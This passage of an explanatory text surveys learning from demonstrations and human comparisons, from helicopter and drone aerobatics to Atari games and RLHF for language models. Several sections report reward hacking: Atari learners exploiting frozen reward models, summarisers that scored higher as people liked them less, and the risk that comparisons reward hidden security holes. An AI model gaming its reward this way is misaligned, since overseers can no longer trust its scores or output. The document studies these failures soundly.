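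Experts manage aerobatic flight because they have practised each manoeuvre until they no longer need to react to every movement. So a few people can demonstrate it on the real machine, unlike the Hopper's backflip.

### Combining several flawed flights

Researchers at Stanford University used such demonstrations to teach a model helicopter aerobatics. Their early paper, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006), describes the first autonomous flip and roll by a real radio-controlled helicopter. The researchers had to specify the path for these manoeuvres by hand, and the helicopter flew them only as well as a novice pilot would. They also tried to write a path for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Every attempt failed because they couldn't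 find a combination of angle, movement and thrust that the helicopter could fly.

They then asked an expert pilot to fly each manoeuvre about ten times and kept roughly the five best. None was perfect, but the pilot was trying to fly the same path each time and made different mistakes. If five flights each miss the intended position by 2 metres, in unrelated directions, their average typically misses by only 2 / √5, or about 0.9 metres.

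However, averaging the recordings second by second would not have worked. If two loops reach their highest point a second apart, the averaged loop is lower and flatter than either of them. The averaged path may also be one that no helicopter can fly. The team therefore treated each recorded moment as

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + drift + random error,

where the state includes the helicopter's position, speed and orientation. The software then estimated the intended path as follows.

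1. It stretched or compressed the recordings in time so that the same stages of the manoeuvre lined up.
2. It looked for the single path that best explained all the recordings and was consistent with the helicopter's physics.
3. It lined up the recordings again using the improved path, and repeated both steps.

The drift term was necessary because even an expert drifts from the starting point during a series of flips. The pilot's advice also helped, such as keeping a flip in one place and a loop in one vertical plane. The team gave the software this advice as extra measurements, with some room for error because no helicopter can flip perfectly on the spot. The resulting loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although the team had not specified that loops should be round.

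Lining up the flights also showed where the equations were repeatedly wrong, so the team could correct them for each part of the manoeuvre. A controller then followed the path, planning two seconds ahead and updating its commands 20 times a second. It flew the tic-toc on the first attempt. In an airshow of many consecutive manoeuvres, its typical position error was 3.29 metres on the first flight and fell to 1.75 metres after the team improved the equations with data from the helicopter's own flights. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than the demonstrations.

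The helicopter avoided copying many of the pilot's mistakes because they varied from flight to flight. If the pilot had made the same mistake every time, the software would have treated it as part of the intended path unless the advice ruled it out.

The helicopter also learned "chaos", a manoeuvre in which it flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. Chaos is often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, and the pilot had demonstrated only the flips. Abbeel and colleagues rewrote the control problem so that the controller flipped the rotor regardless of where the nose pointed, then added a spin of 320 degrees a second.

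All of this depended on an exceptional pilot, Garett Oku. He could fly amazing aerobatics even with unfamiliar helicopters, according to a remark quoted in Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*. Most people who want a drone to do a loop don't have access to such a pilot.

### Teaching a drone to loop with comparisons

Comparisons could remove the need for an expert pilot, because the judge only has to watch. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* with the powerloop, in which a drone flies repeated vertical circles. They trained policies in simulation, then ran them on a real 220-gram drone.

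They changed the standard comparison method to take account of how uncertain the reward model is. Five reward models score each moment of a clip. Their average gives the clip's total score, R, and the amount by which they disagree gives its uncertainty, s. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose A's total is one point higher. If both uncertainties are 0.25, the predicted chance is 99.8%. If both are 2, it is only 64%. The formula used for the Hopper's backflip would predict 73% in both cases.

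The team also gave the policy a random bonus for reaching situations where the five models disagreed. Each time new answers came in, they reset and retrained the model that had predicted those answers worst.

They first tested the method with 1,000 synthetic labels. To produce these, and to measure the results, they wrote their own reward for the powerloop:

reward = 0.5 × speed around the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − penalties for jerky commands.

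| Trained on | Average best score | Standard deviation over three runs | Share of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand-written reward itself | 432 | 191 | 100% |
| Synthetic labels, standard comparison method | 239 | 157 | 55.2% |
| Synthetic labels, new method | 382 | 81 | 88.4% |

The improvement from 55.2% to 88.4% is large, but each method was run only three times, and scores varied so much between runs that some of the improvement could be luck. Scores also rose and fell across the intermediate versions. Accounting for uncertainty raised the standard method's score from 239 to 281, adding the random bonus lowered it to 154, and resetting the worst model raised it to 382. Merk and colleagues nevertheless credit the bonus with one of the two largest gains across their experiments, which doesn't fit the drone results.

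On a simulated walking task, the standard method reached 77% of the score achieved with the ordinary reward, and the new method reached 88%. Both methods' scores varied less between runs than they had on the drone. The new method therefore seems likely to be better, though the size of its advantage on the drone is uncertain.

The labels were synthetic, so these percentages measure how well the learner recovered the team's formula, not how well people can teach a drone.

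### When the judge disagreed with their own formula

The team then replaced the synthetic labels with a person's answers. The person watched 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and answered "I can't tell" for 64 pairs, which left 1,000 labels. The process took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds per pair, but this includes computer training time, so the person may have answered much faster.

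The same person had written the reward formula. The team compared the person's answers with the clips that the formula scored higher.

| | Person preferred clip A | Person preferred clip B | Person called it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula scored A higher | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula scored B higher | 196 | 238 | 39 |

The person made 924 decisions, not counting the 76 ties. The formula matched 561 of them (323 + 238), or 60.7%. Random guessing would have matched about half.

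The formula probably missed something that the person cared about. The person knew exactly what it was supposed to reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement. Careless answers are also unlikely to explain all of it. If the person had always agreed with the formula except when guessing, about 79% of the decisions must have been guesses. Yet the person could answer "tie" or "I can't tell" and did so for only 13% of the pairs. Merk and colleagues suggest that people judge the whole manoeuvre by its smoothness, timing and look, which are hard to score moment by moment.

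But the 60.7% doesn't measure how often the formula was wrong. The system picked many pairs on which its reward models disagreed, and the clips in these pairs are likely to be closer in quality than usual. The formula also always ranks one clip above the other, even when their scores are almost the same. In the tests by Kadokawa and colleagues, people often could not decide between walks of nearly equal quality. Nobody checked whether this person would give the same answers a second time, or whether other people would agree with them.

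Some of the disagreement may come from things the person couldn't see. Suppose one drone flies around the circle at 6 metres a second but half a metre outside its plane. Leaving aside the penalties for jerky commands, it scores 0.5 × 6 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points. A drone that stays exactly in the plane at 3 metres a second also scores 1.5. Someone watching the circle face-on would easily see that the first drone is faster, but would find it hard to notice the half-metre error because it is directly towards or away from the camera.

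Merk and colleagues name this dependence on viewpoint as a limit of their method. They add that people can see the shape of a flight path but not exactly how fast the drone is rotating or how much energy it is using. A judge could therefore prefer a beautiful loop that drains the battery or strains the motors. The team suggests showing clips from several angles or adding information about the controls to the video.

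### What the comparisons achieved

The policies trained on the person's comparisons, on synthetic labels and on the hand-written reward all flew continuous loops on the real drone without further training. The person's comparisons were therefore enough to teach the loop, but so was the hand-written reward, even though it matched the person's choices only 60.7% of the time. The team did not report asking other people which finished flights looked best, so it is unclear whether the human comparisons produced a better loop.

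The drone also learned a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone. The team had no hand-written reward for it and didn't change any of the method's settings. This is better evidence that comparisons are useful, because a person could teach a new trick without writing a new reward. The researchers conclude that non-experts could do the same, but they didn't test this, and the person who judged the loops was an expert on the system.

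A skilled drone pilot could presumably fly both tricks, and the Stanford helicopter had learned loops from a pilot more than a decade earlier, so neither trick shows that demonstration was impossible. Comparisons replaced the pilot's skill here, which is a practical advantage for anyone without a pilot.

Learners also often got stuck after an initial half-flip, which leaves the drone upside down. A judge can't reward the rest of the loop until a clip shows it. The researchers propose teaching the manoeuvre in stages or making the drone explore more purposefully. One rough demonstration of a full loop might also help, as it did when Palan and colleagues combined one demonstration with comparisons for a robot arm.

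### Racing against the clock

In a race, the fastest drone through all the gates wins, however its flight looks, so the result can be timed instead of judged by a person. But finishing time alone is a poor training signal, because an untrained drone never finishes and every attempt would get the same score.

Kaufmann and colleagues solved this by rewarding their drone, Swift, at every moment for progressing towards the next gate and keeping it in the camera's view. Swift learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, without human demonstrations or comparisons. The team also recorded some of Swift's real flights to make the simulator more accurate, then trained Swift further.

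In June 2022, Swift raced three human champions who had practised on the track for a week, in a hangar near Zurich. It won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It responded to its sensors in 40 milliseconds, less than a fifth of the time an expert pilot needs, and took off 120 milliseconds earlier than the champions on average.

Swift also flew differently from the champions. On the hardest part of the track, the drones had to dive through two gates in a half-loop. The human pilots were faster at the beginning and end, but Swift took a tighter turn and was faster overall. The researchers suggest that Swift planned further ahead than human pilots, who plan only up to about one gate into the future. A policy trained to copy the champions would have learned their wider turn.

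The Zurich researchers had organised these races themselves and used a motion-capture system while preparing Swift. The first win in an independent international competition went to a drone from Delft University of Technology, in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how it navigated with a single camera and motion sensors, in a hall with no external tracking. Like Swift, the drone learned in simulation from a hand-written reward.

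The Delft drone's controller sets the power of each of the four motors 500 times a second. A human pilot instead sets the thrust and rotation, and software on the drone converts these into motor commands. Nobody could have demonstrated the motor commands directly, but the controller didn't need demonstrations because it learned from a reward that a computer could calculate.

The Delft drone beat three human world champions in successive knockout heats of two laps each. It finished the first heat in 17.18 seconds and the second in 16.59, while the champions' best time in the whole tournament was 19.71. No champion recorded a time against it, and in the final the drone didn't either, so avoiding crashes mattered as well as speed.

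In the competition's next season, in January 2026, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had the fastest autonomous drone, with a lap of 12.032 seconds to the Delft team's 12.832 (Bernama, *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*, 2026). But the institute's drone lost the best-of-nine final 5–4 to the human champion, Minchan Kim. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, describes how Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew carefully and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover.

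| Race | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Near Zurich, June 2022 | Organised by the drone's developers | Swift won 15 of 25 races |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | Independent competition, knockout heats | The Delft drone beat three champions |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | Same competition, best-of-nine final | Minchan Kim won 5–4 |

These drones can fly faster than the best human pilots but are worse at dealing with accidents. Of Swift's ten losses, eight involved a collision and two happened because it was slower. Human pilots can often carry on after a collision, but Kaufmann and colleagues had not trained Swift to recover from a crash. A researcher on the institute's team told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting and air disturbed by a nearby drone can also make the team's drone lose control.

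Human pilots could demonstrate how to recover, so demonstrations might still be useful in racing. But a drone could also practise recoveries with its existing reward if the simulator reproduced these accidents well enough, which is difficult. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted lap times accurately but not crashes, because it didn't properly model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images.

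## Atari games, where comparisons fell short

Few people can fly a drone through a loop, but almost anyone can play a simple video game. People can also watch a clip of a game and say whether it went well. Games are therefore a good test of what an agent can learn from comparisons alone and what demonstrations add.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind ran two such tests on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons on seven games. In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Both teams blacked out the on-screen score to hide it from the learner, and used it only to measure results and produce synthetic labels.

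### Seven games in 2017

For each game, contractors played for five minutes and then gave 5,500 labels on pairs of 1.7-second clips. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happened, such as shooting an enemy ship instead of getting shot. The team also trained learners on synthetic labels and, for reference, on the real score.

| Game | Synthetic labels, compared with training on the real score |
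|---|---|
| BeamRider | Matched it or came close with 3,300 labels |
| Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Came close in the end, but more slowly |
| Qbert | Came close in the end, but more slowly |
| Space Invaders | Never matched it, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never matched it, but scored 20 points, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Struggled, as did training on the real score |

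On most games, the contractors' labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels. Often 5,500 human labels were about as useful as 3,300 error-free synthetic ones, or 40% fewer. The team thought mistakes and disagreements between contractors might explain the difference. The contractors also worked at uneven rates, so too many labels may have covered the same part of a game. The human results came from one run per game, so chance may also have affected them.

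In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. The learner trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game are confusing. But clip length can't be the whole explanation, because Ibarz and colleagues used clips of the same length, and their learner, which also had demonstrations, did about as well in Qbert with human labels as with synthetic ones.

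Enduro is a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. A learner that presses buttons at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it has few chances to learn what earns points. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the learner trained on their judgments beat the one trained on the real score. This is the best evidence from the seven games that a human judge can add something to a score. However, changing the reinforcement learning algorithm also helped. With a different algorithm, synthetic labels and no demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 algorithm had scored 0. The same change lowered the BeamRider score from 10,000 to 3,000, so the results depended heavily on the algorithm as well as the labels.

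Comparisons could also teach a goal that the game's score doesn't reward. Using about 1,300 of their own comparisons, the researchers taught the Enduro learner to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. It did so for much of the race, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. Since the two costs were already similar, they saw little benefit in reducing the number of labels much further.

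### Why the judge has to stay until the end

As with the simulated robots, collecting all the labels before training worked badly. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, it sometimes produced a learner that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots forever.

An untrained player presumably misses most balls, so the early clips mainly train the reward model to penalize misses. Once the player can return every ball, it can't earn more reward from that model. To train the model to favor winning shots, someone would have to compare them with ordinary returns, but the early clips contain few winning shots.

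Ibarz and colleagues found that even a fully trained reward model can fail if people stop correcting it. They took the reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new learners from scratch. The new learners did not do significantly better in any game than learners trained alongside their reward models, even though the fixed reward models had already learned from clips of good play, which should have made the task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward kept rising while their real score collapsed.

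One cause was that a comparison covers a whole clip, so it doesn't identify the moment that earned the points. The reward model may give some of the credit to the moments just before. If it rewards walking up to a treasure, for example, a learner could walk up to it repeatedly without taking it.

When labelling continues, this behaviour soon appears in the clips and the judge can mark it down. The team found lasting exploitation only when they had stopped updating the reward model, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training too. However, continued labelling requires someone to remain available. In the experiments with human judges, people labelled new clips about every six hours, so a full run required roughly 40 sessions over ten days, even though the labelling itself took only about nine hours.

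### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

Continued labelling doesn't help if the learner never does anything worth rewarding. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer searches an underground temple. The first points come from picking up a key in the first room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the route:

1. Climb down a ladder.
2. Jump onto a pole.
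3. Jump onto a raised platform.
4. Climb down another ladder.
5. Walk left and jump over an enemy.
6. Climb a third ladder to the key.

This takes about 70 correct decisions in a row, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). The chance of finding the route by accident shrinks exponentially with its length. If a player pressing buttons at random had a one-in-eight chance of completing each of the six moves, the chance of completing all six would be about one in 262,000 (8⁶), and a seventh move would make it one in 2.1 million. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that random play in the real game earns its first reward about once in half a million steps.

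If the learner played at random throughout, it might pick up the key about 100 times in the full 50 million steps, but the judge would see less than 1% of these lucky moments. The most labels that Ibarz and colleagues used for one run was 6,800, each covering two clips of 25 steps, so the judge saw at most 6,800 × 2 × 25 = 340,000 steps. The expected number of pickups in those clips would be 340,000 / 500,000, or about 0.7. In the 500 comparisons made before the main training, it would be 0.05. In nearly every pair, neither clip contains any points, so a judge who goes by the score can only call it a tie.

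Learners trained on the game's score have this problem too. DQN, for example, still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames. Learning from comparisons makes the problem worse, because the learner must first find the key, and the system must then show that moment to a judge.

A recording of one person playing the first room contains the whole route. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* describes a learner that starts each attempt from a selected moment in such a recording. If it starts just below the last ladder, it has only one move left to discover. The learner still uses reinforcement learning on the game's score, but it no longer has to find the entire route by chance.

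*Go-Explore* (2019) describes a search program that found its own routes through the game, which then served as demonstrations in place of a human recording. Training on a single route that completed the first level worked in only 40% of attempts, while training on ten routes worked in all five attempts.

### Nine games with demonstrations in 2018

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games used in 2017. They dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are hard to explore. An expert game tester had played each game three to nine times. The recordings for all nine games last less than six hours at normal speed.

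The learner first trained to imitate the tester. It then trained using a reward model learned from comparisons, while still learning from the demonstrations. In some runs, the software also created extra labels automatically by pairing clips of the tester's play with clips of the learner's early play and marking the tester's as better.

The table gives average scores with 6,800 synthetic labels. The last column includes the automatic labels.

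| Game | Tester | Comparisons alone | Comparisons and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | More labels didn't help | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
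| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations made the biggest difference in Qbert and the three games chosen for their difficulty. In Qbert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one recorded game, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them.

About 20 minutes of recorded play got the learner started in Montezuma's Revenge, where nine hours of comparisons had achieved nothing. Comparisons can only rank what the learner has already done, so it needs demonstrations to show it which parts of the game to explore. This is a reason to collect demonstrations first, as Palan and colleagues did with a robot arm. But the learner still scored only 3,000 points, less than a tenth of the tester's score, so seeing the route was far from enough for it to play well.

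Comparisons helped the learner improve on the demonstrations. The team reports that adding them beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, although the paper's abstract counts only seven wins. In Pong, the tester lost by eight points on average, so a perfect imitation would have lost too, but the learner won by 19. The team counted Pong and Enduro as superhuman, and the learner's average score in Breakout was also higher than the tester's best.

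Poor demonstrations could make the learner perform worse. In Enduro, it did better without them because the tester wasn't very good at the game. Strong Breakout players tunnel through the wall of blocks so that the ball bounces around behind it, but the tester never did this. The automatic labels therefore favoured weak play and lowered the score.

In Private Eye, ordinary comparisons seriously damaged what the learner had picked up by imitation. But with the automatic labels it scored 52,000, while a similar learner given the demonstrations and the real score reached 42,500.

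Comparisons had a different weakness in Seaquest, where the learner controls a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for air. It never learned to surface. A judge gives the same answer whether the choice is between 11 points and 10 or between 100 and 10, so the learner could not tell from comparisons how much more a rescue was worth than another shot. The team had also hidden the end of each game from the learner and replaced it with a small penalty, which the learner could outweigh by shooting for longer. A learner given demonstrations and the real score reached 12,400 points instead of 500.

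### When people tried to reward progress

In Montezuma's Revenge, a human judge could prefer a clip in which the explorer climbs down the first ladder, even if he hasn't reached the key, just as the contractors rewarded partial progress in Enduro. Synthetic labels can't reward this progress because they follow the score. Ibarz and colleagues tested human labels only in combination with demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't rule out that human comparisons alone could have taught the agent the route.

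The available results are discouraging. Human labels beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider, did about as well in most games, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The judges tended to prefer clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the team called "reward pits", where the learner repeated the same useless behaviour rather than going further.

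One likely reason is that the reward model scores what is on the screen at each moment. If it gives a high score to a position near the ladder, the learner can collect that score by staying there. Enduro may have been safer because a learner that keeps passing other cars is already doing what the game rewards.

People also judged play by more than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the explorer died, although the game doesn't deduct points for this, and the learner became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learner therefore sometimes benefited from missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

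The judges mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When the team added similar errors to synthetic labels, performance dropped only slightly in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, so few pairs contain any points that a handful of wrong labels can probably outweigh the correct ones.

### Finding something worth comparing

Recent research has mostly tried to improve what the learner finds. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, looks for slow changes in its surroundings that it can control, and uses them to develop skills such as climbing down a ladder. It can then reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge with a handful of choices between skills instead of about 70 single decisions. In Private Eye, finding the gun, an important early goal, takes about 600 correctly ordered decisions. After 6% of the training, one of Wayfarer's skills led all the way to the gun.

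Wayfarer has access to the game's score and uses no comparisons. But it develops its skills without the score, so the same approach could in principle give a judge better clips. Even so, in Pitfall! it never achieved a positive score.

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in robots that learn from comparisons. It calls the problem a "bootstrapping paradox", because a robot needs a reward to produce useful behaviour, but the reward model needs useful behaviour to learn from. The robot starts with a rough formula, written by an AI model that can interpret images, which rewards simple progress such as moving closer to an object. When the robot stops improving, it switches to the reward learned from comparisons, and then mixes in periods of random movement to keep trying new things.

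| Help with exploration | Final success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Rough formula | 67% |
| Random movement | 74% |
| Both | 88% |

In this test, a program that imitated the mistakes and abstentions of AI judges made the comparisons. The program was equally good in all four cases, so the large differences came from the behaviour it judged.

Even when a better option has been found, comparisons may not reveal that it is better. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that comparing good answers with a much weaker one gives people little information about which good answer is better. Suppose answers A and B are worth 5 and 8 points more than a weak answer. Under the formula from the backflip experiment, A beats the weak answer 99.3% of the time and B beats it 99.97% of the time, so in 100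 comparisons each, both would probably win nearly every time. If the judge compares A and B directly, B wins 95% of the time. The researchers' method therefore periodically replaces the source of the competing answers with a better one.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) demonstrates the exploration problem in a very simple setting. A learner chose among 1,000 options, and at the start it almost never picked the best one. Each round, it made 64 choices, which a program compared in 32 pairs. After 5,000 rounds, a standard comparison method had settled on a worse option because it had never tried the best one. With an added bonus for rarely chosen options, the learner found the best one.

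They then trained a language model on about 12,000 maths problems that it had failed to solve in two tries. The bonus raised its success rate on a 2025 maths competition from 23% to between 28% and 29%, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 tries was right. A program checked the answers used in training, so the improvement didn't depend on a better judge.

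## Language models: answers people can rank but not write

Language models mostly avoid the exploration problem that Atari players face. A model trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text can often produce a passable summary or answer on the first try, so people can compare its outputs from the start. Showing it an excellent answer is harder because someone has to write one, which takes time and sometimes expert knowledge. A model that only copies people's answers also tends to stay near their level.

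### What copying teaches

A model learns from a written demonstration by predicting it one word, or part of a word, at a time. As with the reward model in the backflip experiment, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, here the one the model gave to the word the person wrote. Suppose the person wrote "The meeting is on Monday" and the model gave "Monday" a 20% chance and "Tuesday" most of the rest. The penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The penalty is also 1.6 if the person wrote "big" and the model gave it a 20% chance because it favoured "large", even though the first mistake gets a fact wrong and the second hardly matters.

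Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give this as one reason why copying falls short. Another is that the model learns to reproduce bad demonstrations along with good ones. They found an example in a widely used collection of news articles with human-written summaries. Their contractors gave the summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7, but gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of each article. The three sentences were longer, but they still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length, so a model that copied the human summaries perfectly would have done slightly worse than a program that returned the start of the article. Many of the summaries were highlights written for people who had already seen the headline, so some left out a key point.

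### Summaries in 2020

For their main experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used a filtered set of about 123,000 Reddit posts whose authors had added their own short summaries. They trained models in three stages.

1. The model learned to copy the authors' summaries.
2. Contractors compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. It used the same formula as the backflip experiment, but gave one score to the whole summary.
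3. Reinforcement learning trained the summarising model to score highly.

In the third stage, the team subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model that had only copied:

reward = score − β × ln(new probability of the summary / old probability).

The team set β to 0.05, so a summary that became 1,000 times as likely as before lost 0.05 × ln(1,000), or about 0.35 points. The penalty kept the summaries similar to those the reward model had learned from. When the team weakened the penalty in an earlier version, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less, much as the simulated robot arm scored well without opening the drawer.

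Comparing text took much longer than comparing clips of a robot. The team released about 65,000 comparisons, and collecting the training data took thousands of hours of the contractors' time. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, while the people judging the backflip clips took less than four seconds. The contractors wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

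People also disagreed about which answers were better. On one set of comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, so some of the disagreement came from one person noticing something another had missed.

People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own. With 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, the model was preferred 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only learned to copy the authors was preferred 43% of the time, so it did slightly worse than the people it imitated. The best model trained on comparisons had 6.7 billion parameters and was still preferred about 65% of the time after an adjustment for its longer summaries.

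However, the experiment did not show that comparisons are a better use of people's time. The demonstrations came free from Reddit users, who had no particular reason to write carefully, while the comparisons came from trained and closely supervised contractors. A fair test would have had the contractors spend the same number of hours writing good summaries and trained another model on those, but the team considered this too expensive. The experiment also did not test a task that people cannot demonstrate, since most people can summarise a Reddit post.

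### Assistants in 2022

Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to many kinds of requests, such as writing a story or suggesting ideas. Most of these requests came from customers who had tried earlier versions of OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 requests, and the company's language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

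The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Each ranking compares every pair of answers, so ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. Training GPT-3 on these comparisons, in the same way as the summarising models, produced InstructGPT.

| Model trained on comparisons | Alternative | How often people preferred the first |
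|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.3 billion parameters | Reddit authors' summaries | 61% |
| Summaries, 6.7 billion parameters | Reddit authors' summaries | About 65%, adjusted for length |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | GPT-3 | 85% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | GPT-3 with an introductory text to help it follow instructions | 71% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' answers | 73% |

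People even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

These judgements came from the same contractors whose rankings had trained the model, so it might have learned only their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues also hired contractors who had supplied no training data, and these new contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

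The 73% figure is the most relevant here because it measures how much comparisons improved on demonstrations. But InstructGPT had learned from the demonstrations first and then from a large amount of additional human work, so the result supports using both demonstrations and comparisons, as with robot arms and Atari games. It doesn't show how well the model would have done with comparisons alone, or if the contractors had spent all their time writing more answers.

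Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to be most useful later, on tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time. This depends on people being able to judge work they would struggle to produce.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already assumed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that, for many of the tasks we want machines to do, people find it easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. "Easier" could mean that evaluation takes less labour or requires fewer insights.

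One reason they give is that a demonstrator must know which actions lead to success. Someone demonstrating the board game Go has to find moves that will help win the game much later, but a judge only has to see who won.

They also compare the assumption to a question in computer science. Suppose a map shows 20 towns and the roads between some of them, and someone wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once. There are about 61 quadrillion candidate routes (19! / 2). Computers don't have to try them all, but no known method is always fast on large maps. Checking a proposed trip is easy, because it only requires confirming that each town appears once and that the 20 roads exist.

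This problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

The analogy with NP is limited because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. It suggests that, for these problems, producing a solution can be much harder than checking one, but it can't show whether an essay or a business plan is easy to check.

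Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging an answer can be as hard as working it out if the answer is only "yes" or "no". They argue that judging becomes the easier task again if the judge also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to find.

### What buyers don't notice

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the more general claim that solutions are usually easy to check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* contrasts Wentworth's view with that of Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip paper. Wentworth argues that if you thoroughly researched a random household object, you would usually find flaws that make your life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

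The discussion below the essay adds cases where the work is harder to judge. Someone who pays a contractor to write part of an app may be unable to tell whether the code has security holes. Stating exactly what the code should do, so that software can verify it, may take as much work as writing it. In another example, 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product. Even after seeing the product fail, a worker may have no way to find out whether their own part was good.

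Several commenters reply that a check can be useful without finding every flaw. A buyer who spends an hour choosing a refrigerator will miss things, but couldn't have built a better one in that hour. A good code reviewer can also send back code that is too hard to follow. Sending work back helps when reviewers know they don't understand it, but not when they mistakenly think it is correct.

Both sides have a point, because judging an answer can be easier than writing one and still be too hard to do well. For training a model, it matters most whether the judge repeatedly misses the same flaw. If both answers in every comparison contain a security hole that nobody notices, the model can't learn from those choices to avoid it. If only one program has the hole, and leaving it in makes that program faster, people will tend to prefer it, and training will make such holes more common.

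### When an AI system is the judge

The assumption that answers are easier to judge than to write is also less secure when a language model does the judging. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks. The models wrote answers for people to assess and, separately, tried to pick the right answer from several options. In ten of the 13 sets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right one.

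The gap grew when the wrong options were subtle. On one summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the other options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in small ways. People remained accurate in both cases.

Writing and choosing had different scoring rules, so a model's two scores are hard to compare directly. Comparing models with people is more informative, and suggests that although people find judging easier than writing, the same may not be true of machines. But these models are more than three years old, so the figures don't show how well current models judge.

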